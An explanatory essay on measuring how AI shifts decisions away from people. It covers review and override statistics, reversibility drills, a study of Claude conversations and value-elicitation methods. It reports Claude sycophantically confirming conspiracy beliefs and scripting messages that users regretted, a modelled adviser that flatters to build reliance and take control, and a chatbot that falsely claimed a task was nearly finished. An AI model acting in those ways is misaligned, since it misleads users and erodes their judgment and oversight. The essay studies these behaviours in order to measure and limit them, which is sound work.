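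Most of the data for such indicators doesn't exist. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) tried to measure how far economic action has spread from people to AI agents and robots. They had to use indirect figures, such as AI adoption, robot installations, data-centre electricity use and corporate investment in AI ($252.3 billion in 2024). They acknowledge that they did not measure delegation itself, and that comparable worldwide data on delegated tasks and human override is not yet available.

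In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, pointed to the Gradual Disempowerment Index as an attempt to fill this gap. The initiative was meant to track how much agency people are losing over time. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an index under that name.

Anyone who builds an index of human control will have to decide how to combine its parts. If the index averages control over the army and the arts, a country where people control half of each scores 50 per cent, the same as a country where they control all of the arts and none of the army. Most people would rather live in the first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which uses a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, acknowledges that such a number doesn't show how influence is distributed among people or which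 decisions they can still contest. For a similar reason, Gondauri and Batiashvili report each indicator separately instead of using a single index.

### What adoption figures leave out

Until better data arrives, the easiest numbers to get measure how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, argues that these numbers don't distinguish empowering uses from disempowering ones. For example, if everyone has AI write all their code, they may be getting more of what they want.

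According to Bodkin and colleagues, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each report that AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code. This figure doesn't measure how much the engineers decide. It would be the same whether they choose what to build and understand every change or approve whatever the AI writes. It also doesn't show whose influence has changed. If Google needs fewer programmers, for example, those who remain may have less leverage when they object to a contract, and its executives may have more control.

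Anthropic's index of September 2026 looks more promising because it grades AI's role in the company's own research and development. AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, and AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. According to Anthropic's post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude led under 1 per cent in February, and the company used its own models to make the ratings.

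Under this definition, a person still approves the result, so 26 per cent can't be the share of work that people have stopped controlling. But as Bodkin and colleagues point out, that person doesn't have to understand what they approve. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to own work that models do. Selsam is well placed to observe this, but it is one person's impression. Such a fast rise is a good reason to investigate who is making the decisions, but it doesn't show who is making them.

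The forum post suggests interviewing people who use AI in a given job and testing whether they can predict what a system will do. Prediction matters because control is of little use without understanding, and the post gives the example of a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons. The post also suggests applying formal measures of power, which some researchers have proposed as objectives for AI systems.

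### Requiring a minimum of human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. They suggest that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the composition of coalitions as a measurable part of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

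On the five-member committee, requiring one human in every winning majority allows at most two AI members. That leaves at least three people, who can pass proposals by themselves, but the same requirement doesn't guarantee this under other voting rules. Suppose the committee needs four votes out of five and has three AI members. Every winning coalition includes at least one person, so the committee meets the requirement. But the two people can pass nothing unless two AI members join them, and any two AI members can block any proposal.

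A threshold should specify what the people need to be able to do. In a committee that authorises military strikes, the power to block probably matters most, and two people who can each veto a strike may be enough. Power grid operators need to be able to act without the AI systems, because blocking every action in an emergency could leave a city without power. Moon and Boudreaux likewise want thresholds to vary with what each domain needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible.

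A threshold also does not specify who the human members are. If a company's executives appoint all of them, the threshold may preserve only the executives' influence.

### When a human reviewer really decides

The larger problem with thresholds is that a person can be present without deciding anything, like an insurance clerk who approves a claim every 14 seconds. A reviewer makes the decision only if she would reject a bad recommendation and her rejection would change the outcome.

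RAND suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have, and how many kinds of decision the AI system handles. The trend in these figures matters more than any single value, because each delegation may be sensible by itself. But override rates are hard to interpret. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer who overrides 10 of the wrong decisions has the same 1 per cent override rate as one who overrides 10 decisions at random and corrects only 0.2 mistakes on average. And if the system improves until it gets only 4 claims wrong, the first reviewer's overrides will fall from 10 to 2, although she still catches half the mistakes.

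Review time is better evidence that someone did not review a case than that they did. If a file takes four minutes to read and a reviewer approves it in 14 seconds, she hasn't read it, but a reviewer who takes ten minutes may have spent them on something else.

The forum post on measuring disempowerment proposes testing this more directly by sending reviewers cases they should flag and checking whether they do. This would distinguish the two reviewers, but it takes a fair number of planted cases, because a reviewer who catches only 55 per cent of errors will still catch five out of five about one time in twenty.

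Planted cases have other weaknesses. A reply to the post notes that they will mostly resemble the failures people already expect. It adds that oversight often fails for institutional reasons that these cases don't test, such as when an organisation responds slowly to a correct warning or doesn't respond because it fears liability. So an auditor should follow each flagged case to the end and check whether the outcome changed. Even a careful reviewer with real authority could decide badly if an AI assistant had distorted her beliefs or values, which *Who's in Charge?* calls situational disempowerment.

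Software companies have some of the best evidence on human review because they keep detailed records of it. A programmer proposes a change to a program by submitting a pull request, which colleagues normally check before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

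The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month. By then its own labels attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI, up from almost none, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

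Quality didn't obviously suffer, as the rates at which developers undid merged changes and made later fixes stayed flat. That could mean that AI review works well, in which case the company had little reason to keep people involved. It could also mean that some faults went unnoticed, since developers can only undo a mistake that somebody has found. Either way, people lost part of their role in deciding what went into the program, and the company could not see this from its official measure of success, merged pull requests.

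This evidence comes from one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no spending limits on its AI tools. He and colleagues also warn that the exact effect on output is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. But records from open-source software look similar in some respects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. It found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them, and agents had written 72 per cent of the review comments on the rest. It adds that maintainers may have inspected changes without leaving a comment. Bodkin and colleagues also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line.

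Bodkin and colleagues propose testing reviewers' understanding through what they call a comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of research or engineering, and the people responsible have to explain it without AI help, much as students defend a thesis. They must thoroughly understand its design, how it behaves and how they produced it, and know the results well. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands. Someone on the team must understand each key aspect, but no one person has to understand everything. A team that fails must stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until it has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

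The audits are attractive because an engineer who has approved 300 changes without careful review still has to explain them. Bodkin and colleagues also expect audits to make people more careful in advance, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. But they know of no published rule for frontier AI companies that makes continued development conditional on such evidence. The audits would also show only that people understood the work, and a junior engineer may understand a change perfectly but have no power to stop it.

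### Whether people could take decisions back

Delegating a decision to an AI system is much less dangerous if people can easily take it back. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the expertise and institutions needed to do so. Boudreaux gives three reasons why restoring it might become impossible: the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many interlocking systems might cost too much.

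The first problem can arise long before the model's end state. Suppose the planning committee can change its own membership by majority vote. The three people on it can vote off two AI members, but once there are three AI members, people need the support of at least one of them to do so. If the town council can dissolve the committee, the decision is still reversible, unless the council is in the same position. A test of reversibility therefore has to cover who can change the rules as well as who makes decisions under them.

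For the third problem, an organisation can list the other systems that rely on an AI system's output and estimate the cost of replacing each one. It could also switch the AI system off for a week as a drill. Suppose 200 clerks used to process 10,000 insurance claims a week, and 20 clerks are left to supervise an AI system. At their old speed, they could process 1,000 claims during the drill, leaving nine-tenths of the work undone.

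The same drill gives a rough idea of how long recovery would take. If each experienced clerk can train two new ones a year, and nobody leaves, 20 clerks become 60 after one year and 180 after two, so the insurer is back to 200 early in the third year. Starting from two clerks, it would take until the fifth year. With no experienced clerks left, nobody could do the training. These estimates assume that the remaining clerks are still good at the job, which is optimistic if they have spent years watching AI do it. In randomised experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code.

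Boudreaux says that RAND is developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Such an audit would have to cover particular uses as well as the model, because the same model could draft letters for the 200 clerks or replace 180 of them, and only in the second case would the insurer need more than two years to recover.

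## Measuring how AI assistance affects a person's own judgment

Counting decisive coalitions can't detect whether an AI assistant has misled the people in them.

*Who's in Charge?* calls people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Values here are lasting principles rather than passing preferences.

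Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a local project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by convincing her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Or she might know about the species, but the assistant gradually pressures her into agreeing that economic needs come first, which isn't what she really thinks. Or she might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but because she is short of time, she asks the assistant to write her public comment, and it misstates her position. She can look up which species live there, and she can catch a bad comment by reading it before she sends it. A shift in her values is much harder to notice, because she would be checking it against values that have already shifted.

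Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS still gets where he wants to go. The woman could forget how to write formal letters and lose nothing important, as long as she can still tell whether a letter expresses what she means. Deference can be harmless too, as when a patient follows a good doctor's advice. And if an assistant tells her about a public hearing and she attends, it has changed her behaviour in a way that suits her values.

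### 1.5 million conversations

A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are or what they did after closing the chat. The study therefore mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Doctors have this kind of potential over patients because they control prescriptions and much of what patients know about their illness, but whether this harms patients depends on how doctors use it.

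The researchers, two of whom work for Anthropic, sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used Clio, a tool that lets AI models analyse conversations without a person reading them. A small model first discarded conversations that had little to do with the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining 110,233 conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot as severe. AI models then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group.

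To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a classifier that marked everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Fifty conversations are also too few to measure the false alarm rate for severe ratings, which are rare. If Opus wrongly marked as severe one in 150 of the ordinary conversations it rated, it would produce about 730 false alarms, compared with the roughly 1,140 severe cases it found of the most common kind. In a separate check, the small model also missed cases, discarding about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

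With those caveats, these are the shares of all conversations:

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The right-hand column isn't a subset of the middle one, because the researchers also looked for actual disempowerment in conversations with moderate potential.

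Rates varied a lot by topic. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture, and below 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. An overall average therefore depends heavily on how many people use Claude for programming. Rates were also higher among users who were in distress, dependent on the assistant, attached to it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

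When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it more often agreed too readily than made things up, which it rarely did. For example, it told users that everyday coincidences confirmed a conspiracy against them. When it distorted value judgments, it typically judged other people, such as by calling a user's partner toxic. When it distorted actions, it often wrote complete scripts, including romantic messages with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users mostly asked for these responses and rarely pushed back.

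In one group of about 50 cases, people regretted sending partners, exes and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and they returned to the conversation upset. The summary of these cases includes illustrative, non-verbatim quotations such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another group of about 50, people came to believe conspiracy theories and other falsehoods, and some ended relationships or confronted others because of them. Most of these people still believed the falsehoods and had no regrets.

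Regret is a poor way to detect false beliefs, since people have to stop believing something before they can regret it. Many people who regret a message also never go back to tell the chatbot. For these reasons, *Who's in Charge?* treats its figures for actual disempowerment as a probable lower bound, which is fair if the classifier produces few false positives.

### The rise during 2025

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual disempowerment also rose in the summer but fell by the end of the period.

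Nobody has established why the rates rose sharply. The rise came around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, and a new model's effect should appear more suddenly. Users also had more conversations about risky topics, but that doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rates rose within those topics too. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating it.

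Better models could even cause a rise by themselves. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 300 are complaints about basic errors and 40 have disempowerment potential. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, users rate only 800 conversations, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 4 to 5 per cent although nobody is worse off.

### What users approved of

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This was true for all three kinds of distortion and across topics, so the choice of topic doesn't fully explain it. Conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs also got above-average ratings. Those with signs of actual distortion in actions or value judgments got much lower ratings, but this is partly circular, because the signs often included regret.

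These ratings could affect how developers train future models, so the researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers used AI to write 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses, collected 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had another model label them. They then selected the response the preference model scored highest from batches of different sizes. Larger batches give the preference model's scores more influence over the result.

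Suppose half of all the responses are disempowering. A preference model that always avoided them would pick one from a batch of four only if all four were disempowering, which happens one time in 16. One that always preferred them would pick one 15 times in 16, and one that didn't care would do so half the time. The model they tested was close to not caring, since larger batches neither raised nor lowered the rate much. (The labels were noisy. The labelling model sometimes graded the same advice differently because one version added "but you know best".)

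Perhaps short-term approval is a bad thing to train AI on. For example, someone who approves of a breakup message written by an AI usually hasn't seen the reply yet. But people may also want to defer to AI, and may be entitled to. Many people hate writing difficult messages and are glad to have someone else do it.

Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, but hardly anyone wants to believe falsely that their colleagues are spying on them, so for beliefs the problem is much more likely to be the ratings. For actions, a wish to defer could explain much of the approval, because someone who asks for a script, sends it and stays happy with the result may have got what they wanted. Asking the same people again a month later would be the best way to find out. If they still approved, developers would have less reason to discourage scripts. Until someone collects such data, a developer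 that trains on raw approval risks rewarding false beliefs, and the preference model test suggests that standard training won't reliably remove them.

### An adviser that builds reliance

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show how an AI system that seeks approval could gradually take control from someone who is always free to ignore it. In each round, the person follows the AI adviser's recommendation with some probability, called its influence, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The adviser's messages can change its influence:

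new influence = (1 − fading) × old influence + cultivation × (1 − old influence)

Cultivation is how strongly a message builds reliance, for example through flattery. Fading is how fast reliance wears off. The disempowerment index is then:

index = value she could secure alone at the start − value she can expect under the adviser's influence

Her original goals determine both values. The second value assumes that she makes the best choices she can, given the adviser's actual messages and its current influence. An adviser that makes her better off can make the index negative.

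In Oberman's numerical example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy alternative worth 0. Alone, she would always choose the hard task. The adviser always recommends the easy one, and each round it gives either a plain answer or a flattering one. A flattering answer raises her reliance on the adviser by 0.1, but it is slightly less useful, so it earns 0.1 less approval that round. More reliant users are more generous, so each extra 0.1 of reliance earns 0.1 more approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and the adviser values approval in each round 0.55 times as much as approval in the round before.

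The first flattering message raises influence from 0 to 0.10. The extra approval is worth 0.10 × (0.55 + 0.55² + ...), or about 0.122, which is more than the 0.1 the adviser loses by sending the message. The second adds 0.1 × 0.9, taking influence to 0.19, and is worth 0.110. A third would add 0.081 and be worth only 0.099, so the adviser stops. The person then does the easy task 19 per cent of the time and gets an average of 0.81 per round instead of 1.

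The result depends heavily on how much the adviser values future rounds. If it values each round at 0.45 times the one before, the first flattering message is worth only 0.082 and the adviser never flatters. At 0.99, it keeps flattering the person until she follows its recommendations about 99 per cent of the time.

A safety check before launch would find no influence and pass the adviser in every case. Oberman shows that wiping the adviser's memory often enough can remove its incentive to flatter. When cultivation is 0.01 and patience is 0.95, the adviser doesn't benefit from flattery in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. An enforced limit on influence restricts how much more control the person can lose, but neither safeguard restores control already lost.

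The index can also miss a loss of control. If the adviser always recommended the hard task, the person would lose nothing and the index would be zero. But if the adviser's recommendations changed, then with its influence at 0.19 she could guarantee herself only 0.81 per round.

The model makes some strong assumptions. The person either obeys the advice or ignores it, and never uses it to make a better plan of her own. Good advice often helps people plan, though. A driver who hears a recommended turn might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The person's goals also never change, so the model leaves out distorted values. Her ability to manage alone is fixed too, and she would lose more if it faded with disuse. Oberman chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't evidence of how patient real chatbots are.

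The Claude ratings cast doubt on the assumption that flattery lowers approval, because conversations with disempowerment potential were rated higher than average, although these are not quite the same as messages that build reliance. If flattery doesn't lower approval, the patience threshold in Oberman's model falls to zero, and any adviser that gives any weight to later approval will flatter. Short sessions would then do little to remove the incentive to flatter.

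### Testing assistants and interviewing users

A benchmark can test the assistant's behaviour without observing any real users. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on six behaviours that they think support human agency, with 500 simulated user messages for each. One AI model wrote the messages and another marked the replies, deducting points from a maximum of ten. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores describe older systems:

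| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Avoiding manipulation of the user's values | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

Newer models didn't always do better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on maintaining social boundaries, which mostly meant declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser, but Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation. In that test, a user who cares about something unusual, such as palindromes, must choose between it and a conventional benefit, such as money. The model loses points for steering the user towards the conventional benefit, even though some people would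 consider that good advice.

People disagree about such cases. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, individual raters scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. The AI marker scored 0.58 against the human average.

The benchmark also sometimes conflicts with the *Who's in Charge?* definition of situational disempowerment. If a user asks whether to quit her job, a model loses points for telling her what to do. Under that definition, the answer is harmless if it is based on accurate beliefs and fits her values. A high score is therefore evidence that an assistant creates less disempowerment potential, but it doesn't show that anyone's judgment improved. Each test is a single message, so the benchmark can't detect reliance that builds up over many exchanges.

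Researchers can also ask users how AI has affected them. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025, using video diaries and long interviews in the users' homes and offices. People most often said that AI made them feel more capable, and this feeling often mattered more to them than accuracy. One business owner kept using her chatbot after it repeatedly told her that an investor presentation was nearly finished, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. People with unstable lives reported the largest gains, while some confident people with settled lives reported none. One woman who doubted her own abilities wasted hours revising emails because she assumed the chatbot's version must be better than hers.

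Feeling capable is weak evidence of good judgment. Another participant credited her chatbot with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. The classifier in *Who's in Charge?* might well have flagged those conversations if the chatbot judged the two men or told her what to do. She may have been right about both of them, in which case the potential for harm was not realized. To find out, a researcher would need to know what the partner and the manager had done, which neither interviews with her nor transcripts can establish.

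Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, that they deliberately recruited heavy users, and that interviews can't prove that AI caused the changes people described. Google, which makes a chatbot, funded the study.

### From one person's judgment to an institution's decision

The same interviews give some reason to doubt that personal gains lead to influence over institutions. Participants generally didn't feel that AI helped them shape the labour market, government or technology itself, even when it had transformed their private lives. A few did get better at dealing with institutions. One parent, for example, learned enough about autism to question clinicians.

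Distorted judgments would affect institutions most if they were widespread and in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 people comment on the plan to clear the forest, with 5,100 against it and 4,900 in favour. If AI assistants misstate the views of 100 people on each side, the totals stay the same, but if they turn 200 opponents into supporters, the majority flips. Errors could easily go in the same direction when most people use the same few models. *Who's in Charge?* cites a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions people expressed in their texts.

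A randomised trial could test whether an AI assistant distorts the views people express to their local council. Researchers could record residents' views on a real planning proposal, have half of them write their comments with an AI assistant, and compare everyone's comments with their original views. They could ask everyone again some months later to check whether the assistant had also changed what people thought. They would also have to find out whether the comments affected the council's decision, because distorted comments don't affect the institution if nobody reads them.

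*Who's in Charge?* suggests that AI assistance could also have a slower effect, through the economy. Before AI agents replace people, people who work with AI assistants will probably outcompete those who work without them. If the assisted work reflects people's values less well, the economy could drift away from what people want while they still have their jobs. The Claude data can't be used to test this, because it covers single conversations and not what employers did with the results.

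People can also lose influence while their judgment stays sound, as the hammer manufacturer's workers did. An assistant could therefore pass every test of its effect on individual judgment and still contribute to gradual disempowerment by doing people's jobs.

Oberman's guarantees likewise apply only to one person and one adviser. They require a limit on influence that the adviser can't change, and the officials who would have to set and enforce that limit may themselves be taking advice from AI systems.

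## Representing what people value for AI systems and institutions

Companies and governments mostly know people through numbers such as sales, votes and test scores. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that these numbers leave out too much of what people value. Full-stack alignment means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. The layers of the "stack" are the AI system, the company that runs it, and the markets and governments around that company. Aligning only the AI system isn't enough if investors reward the company for something its users don't want.

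### From friendship to revenue

The main example is a recommender system, the software that picks what a social media user sees next. Suppose a man who has just moved to a new city opens an app because he misses his friends. He spends 10 minutes writing to one of them and 40 minutes watching videos, and he later regrets watching the videos.

The recommender records a man's 50 minutes of engagement, but not why he opened the app or which minutes he valued. The company's managers track daily active users, among whom he counts the same as a woman who spent all 50 minutes talking to her sister. Investors look at quarterly revenue, which could rise because people felt closer to their friends, because they scrolled for longer, or because advertisers paid more per ad.

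With these measures, an improvement in his life can look like a loss. If he writes to his friend for 10 minutes, arranges to meet her and closes the app, engagement falls by 80 per cent. If they start having dinner every evening and he stops opening the app, the company loses a user, and eventually some revenue. (Edelman and colleagues note that real institutions aren't stacked this neatly. A company can also survey its users, for example.)

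### Three ways to record what he wants

| Representation | What it might contain | What a recommender might do |
|---|---|---|
| Preference ordering | Videos first, then messages, then closing the app | Show more videos |
| Free text | "I value connection" | Show messages, or videos by strangers with similar tastes |
| Thick model of value | When lonely, he looks for chances to meet friends and for moments when someone confides in him | Put a friend's invitation first |

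A preference ordering ranks options from best to worst, and a utility function gives each option a number. Economists often infer both from what people choose. If a man spends four times as long on videos as on messages, the inferred ordering puts videos first, but it doesn't show whether he values them or watches them out of habit or addiction. Some economists exclude choices that people make under conditions such as addiction, but someone then has to decide which choices those are without help from the ordering. Li (2026) reports in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that philosophers increasingly doubt the common assumption that preferences are concrete manifestations of values.

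A ranking also leaves out the reasons behind it. If the man prefers messages because they keep a friendship going, he would probably welcome a reminder of his friend's birthday. A system with only the ranking has no basis for inferring this.

Leaving out the context of a judgment can even reverse the result. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods for combining moral judgments violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to put one option above another if everybody does. It interprets this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the total. For example, suppose people rate a chatbot's replies:

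| | Frank replies approved | Tactful replies approved |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 9 of 10 | 80 of 100 |
| Personal crises | 30 of 100 | 2 of 10 |
| Total | 39 of 110 | 82 of 110 |

Frank replies do better in both situations, but tactful replies do much better in the total, because people mostly rated those on routine questions.

Developers also write values as free text, for example in a constitution, which is a list of principles used to train a chatbot. Text is flexible and anyone can read it, but it is often vague. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A chatbot told to be helpful could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. Free text can also include anything, such as political slogans or wishes that a chatbot suggested and the user merely accepted.

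A thick model of value is a structured representation that separates values and norms (shared rules of behaviour) from other preferences and records what justifies them. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say.

Thick models and free text overlap, because a thick model can also store its values as text, and free text can include reasons. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which researchers started with two identical models. They trained one on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by affordability. They then trained both models on the preferences themselves. Afterwards, the first model leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, while the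 second preferred accessible art and fashion. So reasons affect how a model generalises, but ordinary documents were enough to supply them.

Training on documents doesn't always have lasting effects, though. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about AI systems behaving well or badly, but the effects did not carry over to more realistic tests of the model as a chatbot and an agent. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because these documents described behaviour rather than the reasons for it.

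### Adding structure

Edelman and colleagues want thick models to meet three requirements. The models should resist distortion by distinguishing values from fads and addictions, and changes of mind that someone would endorse on reflection from those caused by manipulation. They should represent what people value together, such as trust within a community. In education, for example, voters argue about how to raise test scores, and a shared wish for creative citizens may never come up. The models should also generalise to situations nobody anticipated, so that regulators don't have to start again with every new product.

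There are four ways to add the necessary structure, which a single model can combine:

1. Restrict what values can be about, or their format. For the man with the app, "more time online" would not count, because it is at best a means to something else.
2. Tie values and norms to real situations. He would have to point to times when he acted on the value, and a norm would count only if a community actually practises or accepts it.
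3. Test them for some basic kind of fitness. Honesty, for example, is useful to many people in many situations. A norm might have to be one that people can justify to each other.
4. Require a new value to improve on an old one. If he stops following everybody's news in order to be there for a few friends, the change counts as an improvement if he sees that the old value missed something.

Edelman and colleagues also propose using thick models in negotiations between AI agents and in democratic regulation. They acknowledge that the approach is "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their most detailed example is moral graph elicitation.

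### How to build a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define values as criteria that people use in making choices and that aren't merely a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might look for one that is open and is quiet enough to talk in, but only the second criterion reflects something she values. The researchers wanted something more specific than words such as "freedom", which mean different things to different people. Klingefjord pointed out in a 2024 talk with the same title that such words also leave unclear how and when they apply.

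The process starts with an interview in which a chatbot asks each participant how ChatGPT should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If the participant replies with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot asks about a time when they lived by it, or about someone they admire for doing so, and what that person paid attention to. It then writes a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. "Honesty" can lead to several different cards, since one person might look for phrasings that others can't misread, and another for a physical sense of being at ease with what they are saying. Participants can edit their cards, and the software merges cards that express the same value.

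Participants then judge which of two values is wiser in a particular context. One value is wiser than a second if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the second, for example because it clarifies what was important about the second or balances it with something else that matters. This is difficult to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4, the language model behind the chatbot, writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other. In one story, a person who has relied on discipline ends up exhausted, talks to a friend about astronomy, and finds that curiosity works better. Participants say whether the person became wiser, or that they are not sure.

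The graph combines these judgments. Each value is a point, and an arrow runs from one value to another if a majority agree that the second is wiser in that context.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, to select the winning values. In its standard form, each value starts with the same score and passes on 85 per cent of its total to the values its arrows point to. Suppose each value starts with 1 point, and three values have arrows to "igniting curiosity", which has a single arrow to "building confidence". Curiosity scores 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55, and confidence scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02. Confidence wins with one arrow pointing to it, although curiosity has three. This is like filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question.

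A developer could train a chatbot on the graph by finding the winning value card for each context, rating replies by how well they follow it, and rewarding the higher-rated replies. This turns the values back into scores, but anyone who questions a score can trace it to a card and to the people who supplied that card.

### What 500 Americans made of it

OpenAI funded the first trial, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. The institute, where the method's inventors work, recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants could choose from three questions: the abortion question, one from a parent whose 10-year-old refuses to do his homework, and one about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes, and about 97 per cent ended up with a values card.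 The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The best-known result is that 89 per cent of participants thought the outcome was fair, but they were asked only about the position of their own value. Each participant saw their value next to two neighbouring values, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and said whether its position was fair. Edelman and colleagues later described the result as agreement that both the process and the output were fair. Klingefjord and colleagues themselves describe it in one place as people endorsing the winning value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim.

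89.1 per cent said they felt well represented when asked in a separate question. The method also scored higher on the relevant questions than two comparison exercises of 300 people each, in which participants voted on short statements.

Participants were not asked to assess the whole graph, and no chatbot had been trained on it, so these figures don't show that they approved of the whole graph or of how such a chatbot would behave. The figures also come only from Americans, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't know how well the method would work in countries such as Nigeria or China.

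Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Each participant judged three stories, which gives at most 1,500 judgments, or an average of 15 per arrow, so a "majority" could be eight people.

To test whether values generalise, the researchers showed participants cards from all three questions and asked which were wise to apply to their own question. Participants chose 38.2 per cent of the cards written for their question and 38.3 per cent of those written for the others. The values may generalise well, or the cards may be too broad to give much guidance, since the same considerations probably don't matter equally for an abortion and a homework problem. Three questions are also a small sample of what people ask chatbots, and Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that nobody can list every possible use of a general-purpose model.

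The researchers also hoped that values held by people with relevant experience would rank higher without anyone choosing experts in advance. They found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22 per cent of them, or about 13. As more judgments came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes. This result is encouraging but covers only one value.

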